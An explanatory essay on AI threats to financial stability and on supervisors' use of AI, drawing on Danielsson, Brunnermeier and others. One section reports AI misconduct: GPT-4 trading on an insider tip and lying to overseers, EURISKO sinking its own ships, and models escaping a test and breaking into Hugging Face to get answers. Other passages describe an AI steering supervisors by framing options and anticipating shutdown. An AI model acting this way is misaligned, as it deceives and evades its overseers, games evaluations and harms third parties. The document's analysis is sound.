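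Danielsson concludes that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. The run-or-stay game shows how this can happen. Suppose a crisis occurs when resilience falls below 0.5. An attack that lowers resilience by 0.35 causes no crisis if resilience starts at 0.9, but an attack that lowers it by only 0.15 causes one if resilience has already fallen to 0.6. He also warns that past success can mislead the authorities, because they can learn little about a bad day from having absorbed many attacks on calm days.

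A large enough attack would still push even a healthy system below the threshold. Breeden wants the authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before, and such disruption might do great damage without any earlier financial stress. AI has also weakened one of the column's reassurances. In 2016 Danielsson and his co-authors thought that only large states had the resources for a systemic attack, and that such states could probably create the same uncertainty more simply by financial means. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson says that AI makes attacks cheaper and more powerful. Attackers would still need good timing, but more of them might be able to take advantage of it.

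### Automatic liquidity

Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024) that this may be too slow once AI is making market decisions. Danielsson adds that an AI is more likely to run if it expects no timely help. He and Uthemann propose facilities that supply liquidity automatically when stress reaches a set level, and they repeated this recommendation to central banks in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025).

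Adding such a facility to the game shows its benefit. If the central bank is certain to offset withdrawals by a share g of investors, a crisis requires withdrawals above θ + g, and the threshold falls from c/b to c/b − g. With c/b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, it falls from 0.50 to 0.30. A promise large enough to cover any run would remove the bad equilibrium, and if everyone believed it, the central bank might never have to pay.

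The drawback is moral hazard, meaning that protection encourages people to take more risk. If banks respond to the promise by holding less cash, they lower θ. If θ fell by the full 0.2, crises would be as frequent as before, and the central bank would bear a risk that the banks used to carry. The case for the facility therefore depends on banks cutting their own protection by less than the central bank adds, which the model does not cover.

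The published trigger is also in tension with Danielsson's earlier work. In 2022, Danielsson and colleagues argued that human regulators have an advantage because they can be deliberately ambiguous, and warned that an AI with fixed, transparent objectives would be easier to exploit. A published trigger is fixed and transparent too. Traders who know that support arrives after a 10% fall in prices may push a 9% fall further to collect it, and the trigger lets them act at the same point without communicating. The two positions are partly compatible, because a single narrow facility reveals much less than an AI that runs all financial policy, but the 2022 warning still applies to the facility's design.

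### The dispute over ambiguity

At central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole in August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gave them a reason to rely less on ambiguity. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a possible future of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents can predict how central bankers will react but central bankers cannot predict the agents. The agents would then work out a central bank's unstated rules from its behaviour. Brunnermeier recommends simple, blunt rules instead of finely tuned ones, and says that only genuine randomness would remain unpredictable.

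If Brunnermeier is right, the ambiguity favoured in the 2022 paper would be much less effective, which strengthens the case for automatic facilities. But he also expects AI traders to set traps for central banks and engineer situations that maximise bail-outs, and a published trigger would be an obvious target. He does not want central banks to be open about everything, either. Saphir reported for Reuters that his scenarios include central bankers who speak opaquely and act unpredictably to keep AI agents from gaming the system. Brunnermeier calls the analysis speculative and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh these dangers.

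A central bank can make its support harder to exploit by making it less certain, but it then gives up some of the reassurance the promise was meant to provide. In the example above, a facility that is certain to operate lowers the threshold by 0.20. If a coin toss decided whether it operated, investors would count on half as much help, and the threshold would fall by only 0.10, to 0.40.

### Circuit breakers

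Another approach is to slow the run down. Breeden says the Bank of England can use its work with simulated markets to explore whether guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches are needed to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She does not propose a particular design. Anand and colleagues call for such safeguards whatever type of AI investors use, although their simulations did not include these safeguards.

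Danielsson argues in slides from December 2025 that AI systems cannot simply be turned off once the financial system depends on them. He adds that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, and that AI may anticipate the attempt. Brunnermeier similarly calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion".

Danielsson's first two objections are much stronger against a kill switch than against a trading halt, which leaves the AI running and only blocks its orders. His own speed formula supports a halt. If a halt made AI investors' attempts to leave fail as often as humans' do, W would return to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.30, however many investors used AI. But investors who see a halt coming could still sell earlier to avoid being trapped, and AI would probably be better than people at seeing it coming. A halt on an exchange also doesn't stop anyone from withdrawing deposits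 or cancelling credit lines, so a bank that cannot sell its shares may need the central bank's cash even sooner.

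## What can go wrong when supervisors use AI themselves?

One reason for supervisors to use AI themselves is that a central bank has to see a fast run coming to stop it. Danielsson expects AI to work well in microprudential supervision, where the rules change slowly and mistakes are soon discovered. In the 2022 paper, Danielsson and colleagues are much more pessimistic about macro AI. They point to the shortage of crises to learn from, doubt that anyone could tell it precisely what to aim for, and expect the people it supervises to adapt to it.

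### Learning from rare crises

The economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour break down when policymakers try to exploit them, because people adapt. In their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate this argument, known as the Lucas critique, with the textbook example. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so economists thought governments could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. When governments tried it, firms and workers changed how they set prices and negotiated wages, and inflation rose without any fall in unemployment. A macro AI could make the same mistake with banks. It might find that banks with plenty of government bonds rarely fail and require every bank to hold more, but the banks might then buy the riskiest bonds the rule allows.

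Danielsson and Uthemann accept that more data can solve part of this problem. If the records include many policy changes, an AI can learn how people responded to each one, but it can't learn from data how they would respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

Crises are so rare that even perfect records provide little data on them. If crises struck independently at the typical rate of one year in 43, thirty years of records from one country would have about an even chance of containing none. Rarity also makes warnings less useful. Suppose an AI detects 90% of crises in advance and raises a false alarm in 10% of calm years. Over 43 years it would give an average of 0.9 correct warnings and 4.2 false ones, so a supervisor who acted on every warning would be wrong more than four times in five.

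The 2008 crisis shows that plentiful data may not help. Banks had packaged subprime mortgages into structured credit products, which divide the repayments into slices with different degrees of risk. They kept the safest and riskiest slices, where risk modelling was poor. Danielsson and Uthemann consider this the key channel of the crisis, but the danger was visible only across the whole market, which nobody could see. In their May 2025 policy brief, they add that the authorities had not collected the necessary data and that the law prevented them from combining much of what existed. Even with all the figures, an AI would have had to know which of countless possible weak points to examine, and the right one became obvious only afterwards. Danielsson considers the worst crises unknown-unknowns almost by definition, because the authorities would have prevented a crisis they saw coming.

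This may be too pessimistic. Danielsson and Uthemann also trace every crisis to the same few weaknesses, and the volatility study that Danielsson co-wrote found a warning sign that held up over two centuries. An AI could learn to watch for such signs. A supervisor would then know that the system was fragile, but not where it would break or what to do about it.

A macro AI would also need a precise goal, because the AI described in the 2022 paper scores each possible action against one. "Keep the system safe" is too vague. Danielsson and colleagues ask, for example, how to weigh losses to richer people against losses to poorer people. Human authorities often settle such questions only during the crisis. Ministers take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or move large sums from one group to another. Officials, judges and bankers share information they had kept to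 themselves, and the goal may change as they talk. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of Sweden, which found a new solution in 1992 by splitting troubled banks into a good bank and a bad bank.

### How reliance grows

Fixed rules make microprudential supervision suitable for AI, but they also make it easier to game. A firm's AI can study the same rulebook and search for the most profitable way to comply. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that it might find derivatives that give a bank the same leverage as ordinary assets but count for less under the rules. Suppose a bank has capital of 3 and must hold capital equal to at least 3% of its exposures, which limits them to 100. If it replaces 20 of loans with a derivative that carries the same risk but counts as only 5, it can take on another 15, raising its true exposure to 115 while it still reports 100.

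Danielsson calls this "adversarial compliance" in his August 2026 slides. He expects firms with similar AI to hide similar exposures, which may come to light together in a crisis. A supervisor's AI could be harder to game if it responded partly at random, but Danielsson and colleagues foresee legal trouble for a regulator that programs randomness into its decisions.

Danielsson also worries that supervisors will trust AI with harder tasks because it does well on simple ones. He compares this to the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The result is wrong-way risk, meaning exposure that grows as the danger grows. Supervisors come to rely on AI most for the decisions where it is least reliable. A thousand correct decisions on ordinary days are good evidence that the error rate on such days is below about 0.3%, but almost no evidence of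 how AI will perform in a crisis, when banks switch from seeking profit to seeking survival.

Restricting AI to giving advice may not prevent this. Danielsson and Uthemann imagine supervisors who ask an AI how to resolve a crisis and receive one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. If they can't follow its reasoning, they have little choice but to accept the option that looks sensible, and the AI has in effect made the decision. An AI might even frame the options this way to stop its operator from choosing badly, as human advisers sometimes do.

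After some years, the authority may be unable to switch the AI system off, because it performs vital functions that nobody understands. One possible cause, mentioned in Danielsson's December 2025 slides, is that automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to oversee risk. An authority could limit its dependence by rehearsing crises without AI, much as pilots practise landing by hand, but it would then have to keep paying for skills it rarely used.

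Using AI also makes supervisors harder to hold accountable. A human supervisor who makes a bad decision may have to defend it in court and can lose their job. If an AI makes the decision and the bank appeals, nobody may be able to explain the reasons. A legislature can solve part of this problem by making a named official answerable for the AI's decisions, but the bank would still not get its reasons. Another problem is that if one system makes every decision, its errors affect every bank. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest running several systems, but somebody must then choose between them when their answers differ.

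### EURISKO and the insider trader

Danielsson often returns to two cases in which an AI reached its goal in a way that nobody wanted. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered his program EURISKO in a wargame between fleets. It won by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest could manoeuvre better. The organisers changed the rules to stop this, but they got rid of EURISKO only by telling Lenat he was not welcome. Danielsson and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell a human admiral not to sink his own ships. Danielsson and Uthemann report that ChatGPT gives a sensible answer when asked about this, but the story was probably in its training data, so they can't tell whether it would have given the same answer otherwise.

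The other case is a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage share trades. They told it that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about this to its overseers. Danielsson and Uthemann say the model broke the rules "spontaneously", but the study's title refers more narrowly to models "put under pressure". GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same.

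More capable models can still fail in this way. Danielsson's 2026 slides describe a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran in July 2026 without its usual safeguards. Two models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. The test did not involve trading, and the missing safeguards make it a poor guide to ordinary use. But like EURISKO, the models pursued a narrow goal in a harmful way that nobody had intended, and this time they did real damage.

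Danielsson concludes that the usual incentives don't work on AI, because the threat of prison or a lost bonus doesn't deter it. The firm that runs the AI still has reason to avoid fines, and can retrain or replace it. Supervisors therefore keep some influence, but only through the firm, which may have little control over its AI.

### The shared blind spot

A supervisor's job includes finding dangers that no single firm can see. Danielsson argues that a supervisor will fail at this if it uses the same model as the firms, because it will inherit their errors. Suppose a bank's model misses a given danger one time in ten. The bank and the supervisor will both miss it one time in ten if they use the same model, but only one time in a hundred if the supervisor uses an unrelated model that is equally good.

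The supervisor may also become overconfident. If twenty banks use the same model and all report that risk is low, their reports are a single estimate repeated twenty times. The supervisor can mistake them for twenty separate confirmations. In Danielsson's words, "the agreement is read as evidence".

He expects most authorities to end up in this position because they can't afford to build leading models. They can rent models from the same companies as the banks or run less capable open-weight models on their own computers. The exception he names is the Bank of Korea, which has its own platform and a domestic model. In 2023, he and Uthemann recommended that supervisors use different systems from the firms they supervise and consult several vendors on important questions.

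A weaker model that missed the danger three times in ten would reduce joint failures from 10% to 3% if its errors were unrelated to those of the banks' model. This counts against Danielsson's view in the December 2025 slides that the authorities need AI to match the private sector's, at least when they use it as a check. But such a model is hard to find, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

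### Six criteria

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding which tasks suit AI and apply them to the work of the authorities. Fraud detection and a global crisis are at opposite ends of their table.

| Criterion | Question | Fraud detection | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or not available |
| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very low | Full |
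| Objectives | Can anyone state the goal clearly? | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who would normally decide? | A single body | Multiple and international |
| Responsibility | Can people assign blame for damage? | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad is a mistake? | Small | Very severe |

The failure of a small bank falls in between, with limited data and partly changeable rules but a clear objective and moderate consequences. Danielsson and Uthemann don't say how to weigh the criteria, so the table is more useful for ranking tasks than for deciding where supervisors should stop using AI.

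The mutability entry for fraud detection refers to the rules, not to fraudsters' methods, which change all the time. The Lucas critique therefore applies to fraud as well, but AI can cope because it can learn from a constant supply of new cases. People also adapt after a global crisis, but data from the next one may be decades away.

### From rejecting AI to building it

In 2022, Danielsson and colleagues advised the authorities to scrutinise macroprudential AI heavily and reject it if any of these problems became relevant. They suspected that better technology would never solve these problems. By 2023, Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI to spread through the authorities "by stealth" because it would be cheap and effective. In a Systemic Risk Centre article of September 2025, they say the authorities must build AI capabilities into their core supervisory work or risk losing control.

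They now want supervisors' AI to have direct links to firms' AI. A supervisor could ask how each firm's system would respond to a fall in prices or a new rule, and look for cases where many systems would sell at once. They also want the authorities to keep a register of AI use that records which systems each division of a bank uses, where they come from and how their developers trained them. In his slides, Danielsson adds major updates and incidents to what the register would record.

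Their third proposal is federated learning, which lets authorities train a model together without pooling their data. Each authority trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The authorities then combine these into a common model. Danielsson and Uthemann say there is practically no way to recover individual records from the weights. That is too confident, because neural networks can memorise some of their training data and researchers have extracted it. The authorities would need further protection for confidential records.

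These proposals address some of the 2022 objections. Joint training gets around the legal barriers that kept data apart in 2008, but it does much less about the scarcity of crises. At a rate of one crisis year in 43, twenty countries with thirty years of records each would have about 14 crises between them, and several would probably be the same crisis of 2008. A common model would also give all the authorities the same blind spots, recreating the monoculture problem among supervisors.

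The links could provide evidence about reactions that nobody has yet observed, which is an advance on learning from past data. But the Lucas critique still applies to them. A firm's AI may act differently in a crisis than its answers in a test indicated, particularly if its owners change its instructions when their survival is at stake. Firms could also learn from the supervisor's questions what it is looking for.

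The biggest reversal is in the May 2025 brief, where Danielsson and Uthemann propose an AI that would watch for vulnerabilities, test interventions on the firms' AI during a crisis and carry out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision. This is very close to the macro AI of 2022. Yet in the same brief they write that AI can't detect the most serious threats and is least reliable for the most important decisions.

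They therefore mostly accept the earlier objections because they think the authorities need to keep up. They argue that private AI is more likely to run if it predicts that the authorities will respond too slowly, so a flawed but timely response may be better than a sound one that comes too late. This position is coherent, but it depends on how often the system would intervene wrongly, which they do not estimate in the brief.

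Danielsson has also changed his mind about whether AI must be able to explain its reasoning. In 2023, he and Uthemann considered this essential, but by 2025, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, he was telling the authorities to stop demanding explainable models from banks. In the December slides, he argues that explanations given after a decision are partial and often wrong, and that opening up the models would make them easier to attack. The IMF's Tobias Adrian still wants explainability requirements for the AI that supervisors use themselves. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), he also warns that relying too heavily on automated output can create blind spots under stress, and recommends that AI support supervisors' judgement without replacing it.

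### What central banks are doing

So far, practice is closer to the 2022 advice. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 148 supervisory authorities in *Closing the gap*. Only 2% of the authorities had generative AI in sustained use, 16% had limited deployments and another 16% were running pilots. Among financial institutions, 30% said they had fully deployed it. More than half of the authorities said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models.

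The authorities that do use AI mainly give it the easier tasks in the table. One central bank's AI agent identifies high-risk areas at supervised firms and suggests next steps to human analysts, cutting review time from a week to less than a day. South Korea's financial regulator already uses federated learning, with about 130 institutions training a shared model to detect telephone scams. Fernández and colleagues found that even the more advanced supervisors leave the final judgement to people.

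Central banks are also studying how other people's AI might behave. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents that sell together under stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A committee of MPs has accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denies. The simulations could provide some of the evidence Danielsson hopes to get from AI-to-AI links, but they would not test the systems firms actually use. Breeden went further in June 2026, when she said that AI should transform how central banks manage risks and promote responsible use of the technology.

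### What newer AI changes

Several of the 2022 objections were based on the limits of AI at the time. Danielsson and colleagues were thinking of systems like AlphaZero, which plays Go better than any human but can't explain its moves. Language models can at least offer an explanation, and researchers have begun to check such explanations against what happens inside the model. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

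According to Anthropic, these techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. A supervisor could use them to spot a suspicious decision, but would struggle to justify a penalty in court on that basis alone, because a model produces the translation and could get it wrong.

Newer AI has also weakened the claim that AI can't reason about other people. In 2023, Danielsson and Uthemann listed AI with a theory of mind, an understanding of what others think, as "not yet realised". The language models in the mutual fund experiment predicted what other investors would do and acted on those predictions, though the models didn't always agree. Language models can also work with loosely stated goals, such as a request to look for threats to financial stability, without a formula that scores every outcome. But a model that can understand what people want may still do something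 else, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Crises are rare, so even a very capable AI will have few to learn from, though it could make better use of economic theory, history and simulations. Human supervisors also have to work from the same few cases. By 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann were claiming only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in macroprudential work, which is easier to defend than the earlier claim that it would do worse.

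Better AI would not stop people from adapting to policy, and it might help them adapt faster. Even if an AI could predict the effect of every possible rescue in a crisis, elected politicians would still have to decide whether depositors, shareholders or taxpayers should bear the losses.
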